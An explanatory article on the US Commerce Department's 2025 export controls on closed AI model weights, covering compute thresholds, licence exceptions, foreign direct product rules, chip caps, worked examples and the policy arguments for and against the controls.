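# Export controls on closed AI model weights

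## What model weights are, and how export controls work

Export controls on AI model weights are legal limits on sending the core of a trained AI system to another country or to a foreign national. The practical question is whether a state can slow the spread of dangerous AI capabilities by controlling who receives the weights of closed models, while companies and countries race to build better ones. The United States was the first country to try. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on goods and technology with both civil and military uses, added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its control list through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), often called the AI diffusion rule. BIS announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the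 rule, and it removed the entry for weights in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. In June 2026, the Commerce Department had also used export law differently, to block foreign access for 18 days to two models that the AI company Anthropic offered over the internet.

### Weights, training and access

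A large AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers used in those operations. They are close to random at the start of training. The developer then runs huge amounts of text through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. Everything the model has learned, from French grammar to organic chemistry, is stored in the final weights, so anyone who has them and the model's code has the whole working system.

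Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For language models, researchers commonly estimate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The parameters are the weights, counted one by one, and a token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than an English word. The six comes from the arithmetic of training: each token costs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would need

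6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is just above the line of 10^26 that BIS drew in the 2025 rule. The estimate is rough. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case only the active ones count, and the formula leaves out the further training that developers do after the main run.

Copying a model takes far less time and hardware than training it. Suppose a data-centre chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a realistic figure for the chips of the early 2020s. The training run above would then take about 9,500 chip-years, or 100,000 chips working for five weeks. At two bytes per parameter, the resulting file is two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent in under half an hour over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. The law firm Gibson Dunn reported in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access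 to Frontier AI* (2025) that BIS considered evasion a greater risk for weights than for chips, because anyone with a copy can immediately send it anywhere. The recipient would still need about 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each to hold this model in memory, and far more to serve millions of users. That requirement would be an obstacle for a lone amateur, but hardly for a government or a large company.

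The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model through a service, often through an API, where the customer's software sends requests over the internet and receives outputs. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay on the June 2026 order, explains that these customers never see the weights, architecture or source code.

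The difference matters for safety because a provider that hosts a model can refuse a request, keep records, ban an account or shut the service down. Someone who holds the weights can run the model unobserved and train it further, including to undo its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

### The steps of an export control

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Exporters work through them in a set order, which BIS's *Part 732* lays out in detail and Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) shows on a single page.

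The exporter first checks whether the EAR cover the item. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, they cover everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign goods with enough controlled American content, usually more than 10 or 25 percent of their value depending on the destination. Not every export of an item "subject to the EAR" needs a licence, so the exporter then has to check whether this one does.

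Technology and software generally fall outside the EAR once someone has published them, meaning that the public can obtain them and pass them on without restriction. Posting a file on an open website is enough. The exclusion doesn't cover research results that a company keeps proprietary, so the regulations can reach closed weights but ordinarily not published ones. The regulations create this exclusion, and they also make exceptions to it. BIS still controls some published encryption software, as well as computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, even when the owner has posted them on the internet.

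A foreign direct product rule extends US export law to items made abroad with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of that technology. A chip made in Taiwan can be subject to the EAR because of the machines that made it, even if it contains no American parts and never passes through the United States. Each rule also specifies the destinations or users it covers. In the 2025 rule, BIS extended this approach to model weights, treating computers full of controlled chips as the plant and the weights as the product. Gibson Dunn wrote that BIS had arguably claimed authority over more foreign items under such rules than it could police outside the United States.

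Once the exporter knows that the EAR apply, it looks for the item's entry on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. BIS created ECCN 4E091 for closed weights, where the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An item without an entry is classified as EAR99, a residual class that covers most ordinary goods. Exporters can classify items themselves or ask BIS to do it, but a wrong classification does not excuse them from needing a licence.

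The exporter next considers the destination and the recipient. Most entries give one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and the exporter checks these against a chart of countries. If there is an X where the reason and the country meet, the export needs a licence. For a few entries, BIS writes the requirement into the entry itself instead of using the chart. Other prohibitions depend on who will receive the item and what they will do with it, and these apply even to EAR99 goods. BIS can also send a single company an is-informed letter stating that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS used such a letter for the June 2026 order.

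An export can also take place inside the United States. When someone there releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, BIS treats the release as a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons for this purpose. A release can happen through a conversation, or when inspecting an item reveals the technology. This matters to AI companies because many of their researchers are foreign nationals, and an engineer who works directly with controlled weights may be receiving an export. It is much less clear whether an ordinary user receives one by typing a question into a chatbot. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS took the view in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

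Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if it stays encrypted from end to end to the required standard and the owner does not deliberately store it in an arms-embargoed country (group D:5 in the EAR, which includes China and Russia). Anyone who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that this will release the technology, needs the same kind of authorisation as for handing over the technology itself.

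If the export needs a licence, the exporter checks whether a licence exception applies, which would let the export go ahead without an application if it meets the exception's conditions. The 2025 rule included an exception that let companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries receive controlled weights if they stored them securely. If no exception fits, the exporter applies to BIS, which judges applications under a published policy. Under a presumption of approval, BIS expects to grant the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it expects to refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise, so for a company planning its business, the licence requirement is close to a ban.

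### The dangers, and how they spread in a race

When BIS described the misuse it feared in the 2025 rule, it relied on a February 2024 threat assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The assessment covered advanced military and intelligence uses, powerful offensive cyber operations, help for non-experts in developing weapons of mass destruction, and human rights violations such as mass surveillance. BIS gave the example of a model that has learned from data on chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could supply protocols and troubleshooting help that let people without training make a weapon cheaply. BIS repeated the warnings about chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations and surveillance when it announced the rule.

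Some of these dangers depend more on access to the weights than others. An amateur who wants a pathogen protocol needs only a few good answers, and could get them from an online service if the provider's safeguards failed. Having the weights helps such a person mainly by removing those safeguards. An army or security service has stronger reasons to want its own copy. It can run the model on a closed network and adapt it to secret data, without the risk that an American company will read its requests or cut off its access. Controls on weights therefore affect how states use a model more directly than they affect misuse that requires only a few outputs.

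Competition makes all of this harder to contain. Companies and countries that expect their rivals to move fast have reason to do the same, and to take what they can from whoever is ahead. Capabilities spread from the leader in four main ways.

The simplest way for weights to go abroad is for the developer to release them, either by publishing them for everyone or by giving them to a chosen partner in another country. Developers who publish often do so to win users from a stronger competitor. A licence requirement can stop a private transfer, but it does not apply to publication because export controls exclude published information.

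A developer can imitate a stronger model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only access to the stronger model's outputs, which its owner sells to customers.

Model weights can be stolen through a break-in or by a disloyal employee, and theft is attractive because the weights are easy to copy. Thieves won't apply for an export licence, so export rules can help only indirectly, by requiring lawful holders to guard their copies or by adding to the penalties a thief faces.

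The last route is for a rival to train its own model. A country with enough chips, data, electricity and skilled engineers can build a comparable model without receiving anything from the leader's model. Export controls on weights don't affect this route, so a state that wants to slow the rival has to control those inputs.

The United States chose to control chips. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips, the machines that make them, the parts of those machines, and the software for designing chips and equipment, all areas where American and allied companies held a large technical lead. According to Gibson Dunn, a leading reason was China's use of AI for military modernisation and surveillance. BIS updated the controls in October 2023, then clarified and extended them in 2024. In October 2024 it also made it easier for approved data centres abroad to receive advanced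 chips. Enforcement was uneven. According to BIS, Chinese companies bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where the restrictions did not apply, and some rented computing power in data centres outside China instead. By the end of 2024 the control list had detailed entries for the chips that train advanced models and for the machines that make those chips, but none for the models' weights.

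## What the January 2025 rule required for closed weights

BIS filled that gap by adding one entry, ECCN 4E091, to the control list, and wrote the rest of the weight control around it. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it and until 15 January 2026 to meet the security conditions for storing weights. BIS explained the rule in a preamble and amended the regulations in the operative text. The two differ in several places, and some of the differences determine whether a model needs a licence. Where they conflict, the operative text is binding, though the preamble can help interpret it.

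### Which models the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the parameters, or weights, of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS left out the model's code and architecture, which outsiders can often find or reconstruct but cannot use without the weights.

The count of operations includes the main training run and everything after it, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), but not collecting and cleaning the data. In its worked example, BIS arrived at the estimate researchers use, six operations per parameter for each piece of data. The exporter counts the operations that training requires in principle, so inefficient hardware does not raise the total.

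Developers also train models on text that other models have written, and counting only the final training run would miss the computation behind that text. BIS addressed this in a technical note that applies when more than ten percent of a model's training operations involve unpublished data from a single other model. The developer then has to add the operations used to generate that data and, if the other model's weights are closed, the operations used to train that model.

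Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and a fifth of them involve unpublished text from a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The count becomes

3 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^26 = 2.3 × 10^26,

plus a little for generating the text, so the new model crosses the line although its own training run was well below it. If the text had come from an open-weight model, the company would have added only the operations for generating it. If someone had published the text, the company would have added nothing.

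A developer can't avoid the count by spreading the data over several closed models, because the ten percent threshold then applies to all of them together. The developer adds the training operations of only the largest, however. Each operation counts once, so if model A produced training data for models B and C, and both of those produced data for model D, the operations for A enter D's total only once. A company that trains on a competitor's outputs will rarely know how much computation the competitor's model took, since developers of closed models seldom publish the figure.

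*Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says the controls would "initially" apply at a level of 10^26. BIS used training compute as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

### Published weights and models built on them

The entry did not cover published weights, however much computation had been used to train them. Most published technology is outside the EAR anyway, and BIS repeated the point in a note to the entry. BIS also stated in its conditions for approved data centres that they did not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights, data or code. A developer could therefore remove its own model from the control by publishing the weights.

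A company can also take an open-weight model, train it further and keep the result closed. BIS left such a model uncontrolled unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The preamble gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but 2.5 × 10^25 is more likely correct because it is exactly 25 percent of the 10^26 threshold. The National Law Review, a legal news site, also used 2.5 × 10^25 in its summary.

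For example, a company might add 3 × 10^25 operations to a published model that took 9 × 10^25. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the 10^26 threshold, and the extra training exceeds the limit, so the entry covers the new weights. If the company adds only 2 × 10^25, the total is still above the threshold, but the entry does not cover the weights because the extra training is within the limit.

### How the line moved with open models

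BIS also excluded some closed models from the licence requirement, since there was little point in controlling them if anyone could download a stronger model. The preamble describes the excluded models as those "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", but the operative note sets the limit by training computation. It excludes any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one.

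The entry covers a closed model only if the number of operations that went into it is at least 10^26 or the number needed to match the best published model, whichever is larger.

When BIS issued the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10^26 operations. M was therefore probably below 10^26, and the exclusion would not have exempted any closed model from the licence requirement at first. If a developer then published a stronger model, and matching it would take 3 × 10^26 operations with the best published methods, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would then no longer need a licence.

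BIS added that M "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Training methods improve quickly, and without this sentence a better method could bring a model back under the control after its owner had lawfully sent copies abroad. If a researcher later published a way to match the same open model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would stay at 3 × 10^26, because it could go up but not down.

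The exclusion becomes hard to apply when a strong open model used little computation. For example, an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations might outperform a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. If the open model's developer has published its methods, M is then at most 4 × 10^25, so the working threshold stays at 10^26 and the closed model still needs a licence, although anyone can download a better model. Under the preamble, the closed model would not need a licence. This case matters because open developers with fewer chips have strong reasons to train with less computation.

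The answer may change if the open developer publishes its weights but keeps its training method secret. The note refers to the most efficient *published* methods, and building an equally capable model with those might take 3 × 10^26 operations. M would then be 3 × 10^26, and the closed model would not be controlled. The exporter has to estimate how many operations a training run would take when nobody has carried it out.

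The rule also does not settle how to set M when the open model learned from a closed one. Under BIS's method for counting generated data, an open model that took 4 × 10^25 operations and relied heavily on a closed teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 has a total of at least 2.4 × 10^26. If that total sets M, the teacher falls below the threshold because a competitor copied it, and its owner can export it. But M would be lower if a published method could reach the same capability with less compute and without the teacher.

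Because the note compares models by training computation, it can also exclude a model that BIS had good reason to control. Suppose the best open model was trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, and a closed developer uses private methods to train a much stronger model with 4 × 10^26. The note excludes the stronger model because it used less computation. BIS recognised in the preamble that closed developers had private methods that produced more capability from the same computation, but the operative test does not account for them.

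To apply the exclusion, someone also has to decide which published model is the most advanced. BIS called for "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", or standard tests, but did not name the tests or say how much each should count. If one open model led in mathematics and another in biology, the importance given to each test could determine which model set the threshold.

An exporter would have worked through these questions in roughly the following order:

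1. Count the training operations, adding those behind any generated data where the note requires it. If the total is below 10^26, the entry does not apply.
2. Check whether the weights are published, or whether the model builds on published weights with additional training inside the limit. In either case the entry does not apply.
3. Compare the count with the number of operations needed to match the best published model.

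The exporter could do the first two steps itself. For the third, BIS let it classify its own model if it relied on published BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models for the government. Otherwise, it could ask BIS for a formal classification. BIS did not list a company's own benchmark results as grounds for self-classification, so a company that wanted to be safe would have had to wait for the government. This arrangement is not well suited to an industry in which the leading open model can change within weeks.

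### Who could receive controlled weights

The owner of a model covered by the entry needed a licence to export its weights to any country, including Canada and Britain. The requirement also applied to *reexports* from one foreign country to another and *transfers* between users within a foreign country. BIS gave regional stability as the main reason for control. For Iran, Syria and North Korea, it added separate US anti-terrorism controls.

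License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization), the only licence exception that BIS made available for these weights, allowed some companies to receive them without a licence. A company qualified if it was headquartered in the United States or in one of 18 partner countries: Canada, five in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand) and twelve in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland). It could receive the weights at home or at a site anywhere abroad except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, provided that the site met BIS's security conditions. An American company could therefore store its best model in Brazil or Kenya to give customers there faster service.

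The security condition seems to have applied inside partner countries too. The only operative paragraph that authorises shipments of weights includes the storage requirement and makes no exception for sites in those countries. One passage of the preamble describes the exception for partner countries without mentioning security, but another makes security measures a condition for every recipient. Unlike exporters of chips under the same exception, exporters of weights did not have to obtain a signed certificate from the recipient and send it to BIS before shipping, so BIS would have known less about where the weights were than about where the chips were.

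Everyone else had to apply for a licence, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial. The operative text applies this presumption to end users whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are outside the partner countries. It would therefore have covered a Saudi company's subsidiary in France, even though France is a partner country. The National Law Review summarised the policy by country, with a presumption of approval for partner countries and of denial everywhere else. That is close to the preamble, but going by destination alone would give the wrong result for such a subsidiary.

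The licence requirement covered every country, so without an exemption it would have applied to every deemed export, including one to a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco. BIS exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in partner countries, whatever the employee's nationality. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American AI company could therefore work directly with controlled weights without a licence. The exemption did not cover staff of companies based elsewhere, and visiting researchers and short-term contractors could not assume that it covered them.

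### Weights trained outside the United States

A control limited to American weights would have given companies a reason to train abroad, so BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights. The rule brought the weights of a foreign-trained model under US law if the model met the terms of ECCN 4E091 and the developer had trained it on controlled chips or computers.

Suppose a French company trained a closed model in Paris with 3 × 10^26 operations, using advanced chips that were subject to the EAR. Under the 2025 rule, the company would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. Because France is a partner country, the company could have used License Exception AIA to send them to a secure site of its own in Brazil. An Emirati company that trained the same model on the same kind of chips in Abu Dhabi would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad, and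 would have faced a presumption of denial if the recipient was also based outside the partner countries.

Foreign developers could not escape the control by modifying the model later, even on uncontrolled chips. BIS specified that the rule still applied after fine-tuning and after quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to make the file smaller. However, the rule did not cover a model whose developer had used no American weights and no equipment subject to the EAR at any stage.

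An Indian company's American subsidiary could rent chips from an American cloud provider, train a controlled model in the United States and then send the weights to India. BIS added a warning about this to its guidance for exporters, but did not generally forbid American providers from selling the service. Under the guidance, a provider that helped a company based outside the partner countries train such a model should ask whether the customer meant to export it. If so, the provider should apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the warning risked liability for aiding a violation.

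### Use without possession

In the preamble to the 2025 rule, BIS wrote that it imposed no new restrictions on applications and APIs, and that it intended customers around the world to keep using even the most advanced models through them. A bank in Mumbai that could not obtain a model's weights could still pay to query the model. Customers could also rent chips abroad for *inference*, or running a finished model to produce outputs.

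Under the operative conditions for approved data centres, BIS would prohibit API access or rented inference there only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. Older controls still applied. For example, approved data centres had to prevent the use of controlled items to support military or intelligence bodies of the arms-embargoed countries.

BIS let operators of approved data centres fine-tune controlled models in countries where they could not train such models from scratch, as long as the fine-tuning used at most 25 percent as many operations as the original training. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would be 5 × 10^25, which is more than enough to adapt the model to a company's documents or a local language. BIS did not specify whether several rounds of fine-tuning counted together, so an operator could have treated each round as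 having its own 25 percent allowance.

### The chip limits behind the weight control

BIS also limited access to advanced chips, because a company that was refused the weights could try to train an equivalent model. The rule divided countries into three groups for chip exports. Companies based in partner countries could generally obtain advanced chips there without a licence once they had certified how they would use them. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau stayed under the existing strict controls. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, could obtain chips in limited numbers.

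BIS set the limit for each of these remaining countries at 790 million units of "total processing performance" for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. It would presume to approve licences up to that total and would deny them afterwards. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when BIS wrote the rule, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so one chip has a score of

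989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

Dividing 790 million by 15,800 gives about 50,000 H100 chips. A country that gave the United States suitable security assurances could have up to twice as many.

Fifty thousand chips are fewer than the leading companies were using, but enough to reach the threshold for controlled weights, 10^26 operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, together they reach it in about 58 days. A single company that controlled a country's whole allocation could have trained a model at that threshold. In practice, several companies and public bodies would share the chips and use many of them to serve customers. BIS also expected the most advanced models to keep growing, so a model at 10^26 operations would have fallen further behind each year.

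BIS could approve larger data centres in advance as "validated end users". Companies based in partner countries could seek one approval for sites around the world, while other companies could seek approval country by country. In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS explained that chips for approved data centres would not count towards the national cap. Each centre approved under the country-by-country route had its own allowance, which rose from about 40,000 H100 equivalents at the start of 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these allowances to stay about a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

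Clusters that large could train many models above 10^26, so BIS added a direct limit on their use. The operator of an approved data centre could not train all or part of a model covered by ECCN 4E091 outside the partner countries without permission. It also could not rent out chips, wherever they were, to train such a model for a company based outside the partner countries. Microsoft could have built an approved data centre in Malaysia and used it to serve customers there, but not to train its next leading model. It also could not have trained such a model in Ireland for an Indian customer. Companies in partner countries that obtained chips under License Exception AIA also had to promise not to offer this training service.

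The restrictions left an Indian company one route to a model above 10^26, which was to train it on its own chips, obtained under an ordinary licence within the national cap. The rule did not itself forbid this, but BIS could have done so through a condition on the licence. Without such a condition, the company could have used the model in India, since keeping weights where they were trained is not an export or a transfer. The foreign direct product rule would have applied once the company tried to send the weights to someone else.

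### Three models and three shipments

The table shows how the entry would have applied to three hypothetical models, one of them at two different times. None of them uses generated data unless noted, and no published model has yet raised the threshold above 10^26.

| Model | Does ECCN 4E091 cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Alder: closed, 3 × 10^25 operations | No | The count is below 10^26. It would rise above 10^26 if more than a tenth of the training used unpublished text from a closed model of 2 × 10^26. |
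| Birch: closed, 2 × 10^26 operations, ahead of every open model | Yes | The count is above 10^26, and a developer could match the best open model with fewer operations. |
| Birch, after an open model matches it | It depends on the computation needed to match the open model | At 3 × 10^26, Birch goes free. At 4 × 10^25, it still needs a licence. |
| Cedar: published, 5 × 10^26 operations | No | The owner has published the weights. |

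In the third row, if matching the open model takes exactly 2 × 10^26 operations, Birch stays under the control, because the exclusion requires it to have used *fewer*. If the open model took very little compute to train, the preamble doesn't clearly release Birch either, because a model that only equals another is not "less powerful". BIS's reasoning would support releasing Birch from the control, because nobody has to steal it when an equally good model is free to download. A careful owner would ask BIS for a classification before sending the weights anywhere.

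If publishing Cedar made it the most capable open model, and nobody could match it with published methods using fewer than 5 × 10^26 operations, the working threshold would rise to that number. Birch would then be exempt from the controls, even if it were still more capable than Cedar.

Now suppose that Birch is still ahead, and that its American owner wants to send the weights to three companies.

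The first recipient is a British company that operates a data centre in Malaysia. The licence requirement is worldwide, but License Exception AIA applies if the site meets the security conditions, because the company has its headquarters in a partner country and Malaysia is not under an arms embargo. The owner can then send the weights without applying to BIS, and Malaysian customers can use Birch through an API. If BIS has also approved the data centre as a validated end user, the company can fine-tune Birch there with up to 5 × 10^25 operations. It cannot give a copy to a Malaysian company without a licence, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial.

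The next recipient is an Indian company in Bengaluru. India is not a partner country, so the licence exception does not apply, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial to a licence application. Sending the weights to the company's London office would not help, because its headquarters would still be in India. The company can use Birch through an API, download Cedar, or train its own model with the chips it can get.

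The last is a company in Germany with a Chinese parent. BIS stated in the preamble that the exception was unavailable if the ultimate parent was based outside the partner countries. The operative paragraph on weights is drafted more loosely. It opens the exception to entities headquartered in a partner country *or* with an ultimate parent headquartered in one, so if the German company has its own headquarters in Munich, it seems to meet that test whoever owns it. The licensing policy is consistent with the preamble, since a parent outside the partner countries is enough to trigger the presumption of denial. The owner of Birch should therefore expect a refusal. The owner could still sell the German company access through an API, unless an older restriction applied to the company or to its planned use of the model.

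## The case for controlling closed weights

Supporters of the weight control argued that existing US limits on chips can keep a rival from training an advanced model, but achieve much less if the rival can obtain a finished one. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation RAND, described the 2025 rule as an attempt to reconcile three aims: keeping the United States and its partners ahead in AI, managing the security risks, and letting useful technology spread. In Heim's account, BIS pursued all three through compute, the processing power that AI chips supply.

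### Why chip controls need a weight control

A developer needs data, algorithms and chips to train a model. In the Lawfare podcast *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), Heim pointed out that chips are the easiest of the three for a government to control because they are the only physical product. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, added that the supply chain for advanced chips is very narrow. It depends on so much specialised investment and expertise that Egan did not expect any other country to pay for a rival one. Heim had looked for signs of a Chinese alternative in a database of about 800 AI models kept by the research group Epoch AI. The database gave the training hardware for 250 of them, and only two had used chips from the Chinese company Huawei, though some of the others may have too.

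Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Twenty-five chips could hold the introduction's one-trillion-parameter model, which took 100,000 to train. At $20,000 each, Heim's minimum price for a leading chip, the training cluster would cost $2 billion and the 25 chips $500,000. This comparison overstates the cost of training any one model, because the developer can reuse the cluster, but a company that receives the weights doesn't need the cluster.

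BIS's exemption for small chip orders illustrates the problem. Buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries could order up to about 1,700 advanced chips without a licence. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, described most such orders as low-risk purchases, especially those by universities, medical institutions and research organisations. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 1,700 of them would need

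10^26 ÷ (1,700 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.5 × 10^8 seconds,

or more than four and a half years, to reach the threshold for controlled weights. The same chips could hold 68 copies of the finished model. A limit that makes training impractical may therefore do little to prevent use.

Smuggling makes this worse, since 25 chips are much easier to hide than 100,000. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes smugglers who packed AI chips alongside live lobsters. It also cites Singaporean prosecutors who alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A single leaked copy of the weights gives a rival the whole model, which it can then copy and run as many times as its chips allow, whereas each smuggled chip adds only a little to its computing power.

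Such a leak would weaken chip controls but not make them useless. Heim said in the interview that newer models do better when they compute for longer before answering, and that one had used more than $20,000 of computing power on a single task in a reasoning test. A country with few chips could run a leaked model, but not for millions of people or on many hard problems at once.

### How closed weights end up abroad

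Closed developers have strong commercial reasons not to share their weights, so one may ask why a government should restrict a transfer that no company wants to make. Neither the White House fact sheet nor BIS's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), cited a developer that was about to give its weights to a rival. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that no existing model reached the threshold.

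Weights can cross a border without being sold, because a developer that runs its model in a foreign data centre has to put a copy there. American cloud companies already operate data centres around the world, so this is an ordinary way to serve foreign customers. Moving usable weights to such a site is an export even if the same company sends and receives them.

A developer can also work with a foreign cloud company, whose staff may then control the building, the network and the machines. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Heim gave the example of Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which had sought US approval to build more data centres there. According to Egan, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was closely involved in setting the conditions. The negotiation concerned chips, but a data centre that runs an American model also stores the model's weights.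 Heim preferred published rules to private deals like this one, because companies would know the requirements in advance. Heim also trusted Microsoft more than a local company to run a data centre in the Emirates.

Some governments want more independence than a foreign-owned data centre can give them. In a sovereign deployment, the model runs in facilities that the customer's government controls, perhaps on a network with no connection to the developer. The developer must then hand over a copy of the model, even if only inside locked hardware. A rich government can press hard for such terms. Anthropic wrote in its comment that some countries would offer American companies hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy to build AI infrastructure on their territory.

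These arrangements answer part of the objection, because they give a government good reason to regulate how companies store weights abroad. But a developer that uses any of them is still trying to keep its model secret, and would probably refuse to give a copy to a Chinese competitor even if the law allowed it. The licence requirement would have mattered most for deals that companies wanted to make, where BIS could have set the conditions.

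### Security terms in a race for customers

BIS intended the storage conditions to make such deals possible as well as safer. The White House described the conditions as a way to let companies store and use closed models around the world while helping to keep adversaries from accessing them. According to the BIS announcement, foreign organisations that accepted the safety and security conditions would get access to advanced models and large chip clusters.

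Setting these terms early helps because a government can't retrieve weights once someone has copied them from a poorly guarded site. Because no existing model was above the threshold, BIS could have had its conditions in place before the first controlled copy went abroad.

Competition gives companies a reason to accept weaker security. Suppose two American developers want to host their models for a government in the Gulf. One asks for six months to secure the data centre, while the other offers to start next week. The faster bidder may win the contract. If thieves later steal its weights, it bears only part of the loss, because the theft also hurts its competitors and anyone the thieves attack with the model. The careful developer then has a reason to take less care next time. A rule that binds both companies removes the advantage of skipping security.

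Heim expected the largest cloud companies to comply without much difficulty, since they already met the data-centre requirements and might need to do only a little more to protect weights. New providers would find it harder. The research firm Rhodium Group pointed out in *Silent Saboteurs* that BIS gained leverage by restricting everyone and then exempting those who complied. BIS could use this leverage to make data-centre operators track and report where they had deployed advanced chips and closed weights.

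The storage conditions had a large gap, which Heim acknowledged. Export law does not apply to transfers within the United States, where developers train and run most of the leading models, and Heim knew of no equivalent requirement to protect weights there. Thieves usually steal data over a network, so they can choose whichever copy is easiest to reach. Strong safeguards in Malaysia add little if the same company guards its weights badly in California. The rule could keep foreign copies from becoming the easiest target, but it could not secure the copies in the United States.

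Support for the overseas conditions continued after the Trump administration decided to replace the rule. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the secretaries of state and commerce asking for strong security requirements for overseas data centres in the new version. They also wanted the new version to encourage companies to keep most of the computing infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States.

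### Buying time or keeping the lead

Some supporters of the controls hoped to gain a limited delay and to secure the copies that went abroad. Others wanted the United States to stay ahead permanently. The officials who introduced the rule used both arguments.

The day before the announcement, a senior White House official told reporters that estimates put American models six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that "every minute counts", according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025). Three more months would lengthen that lead by between a sixth and a half. Egan, however, did not think the rule would make a substantial difference to China's effort to catch up, because China was already investing so much and doing so much covertly. Egan therefore put more weight on the security requirements, which would protect valuable American technology abroad.

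A later RAND study, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), explains why controls of this kind may only delay actors from acquiring an AI capability. It models actors who compare the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. Suppose a capability is worth $100 million to a group and would cost it $80 million. If a control raises the cost by half, to $120 million, the group gives up. But the underlying cost falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Once it reaches $60 million, the group would pay only $90 million even with the control, so acquiring the capability is worthwhile again. Over time, more actors reach this point, and the government has to watch all of them.

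Sytsma concluded that governments should use the delay that weight controls create to build defences against the harms themselves. They could focus on the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce even after the model is easy to get. For a biological weapon, that might mean controlling laboratory materials. On this view, a weight control can succeed even if it eventually stops working, as long as someone uses the delay.

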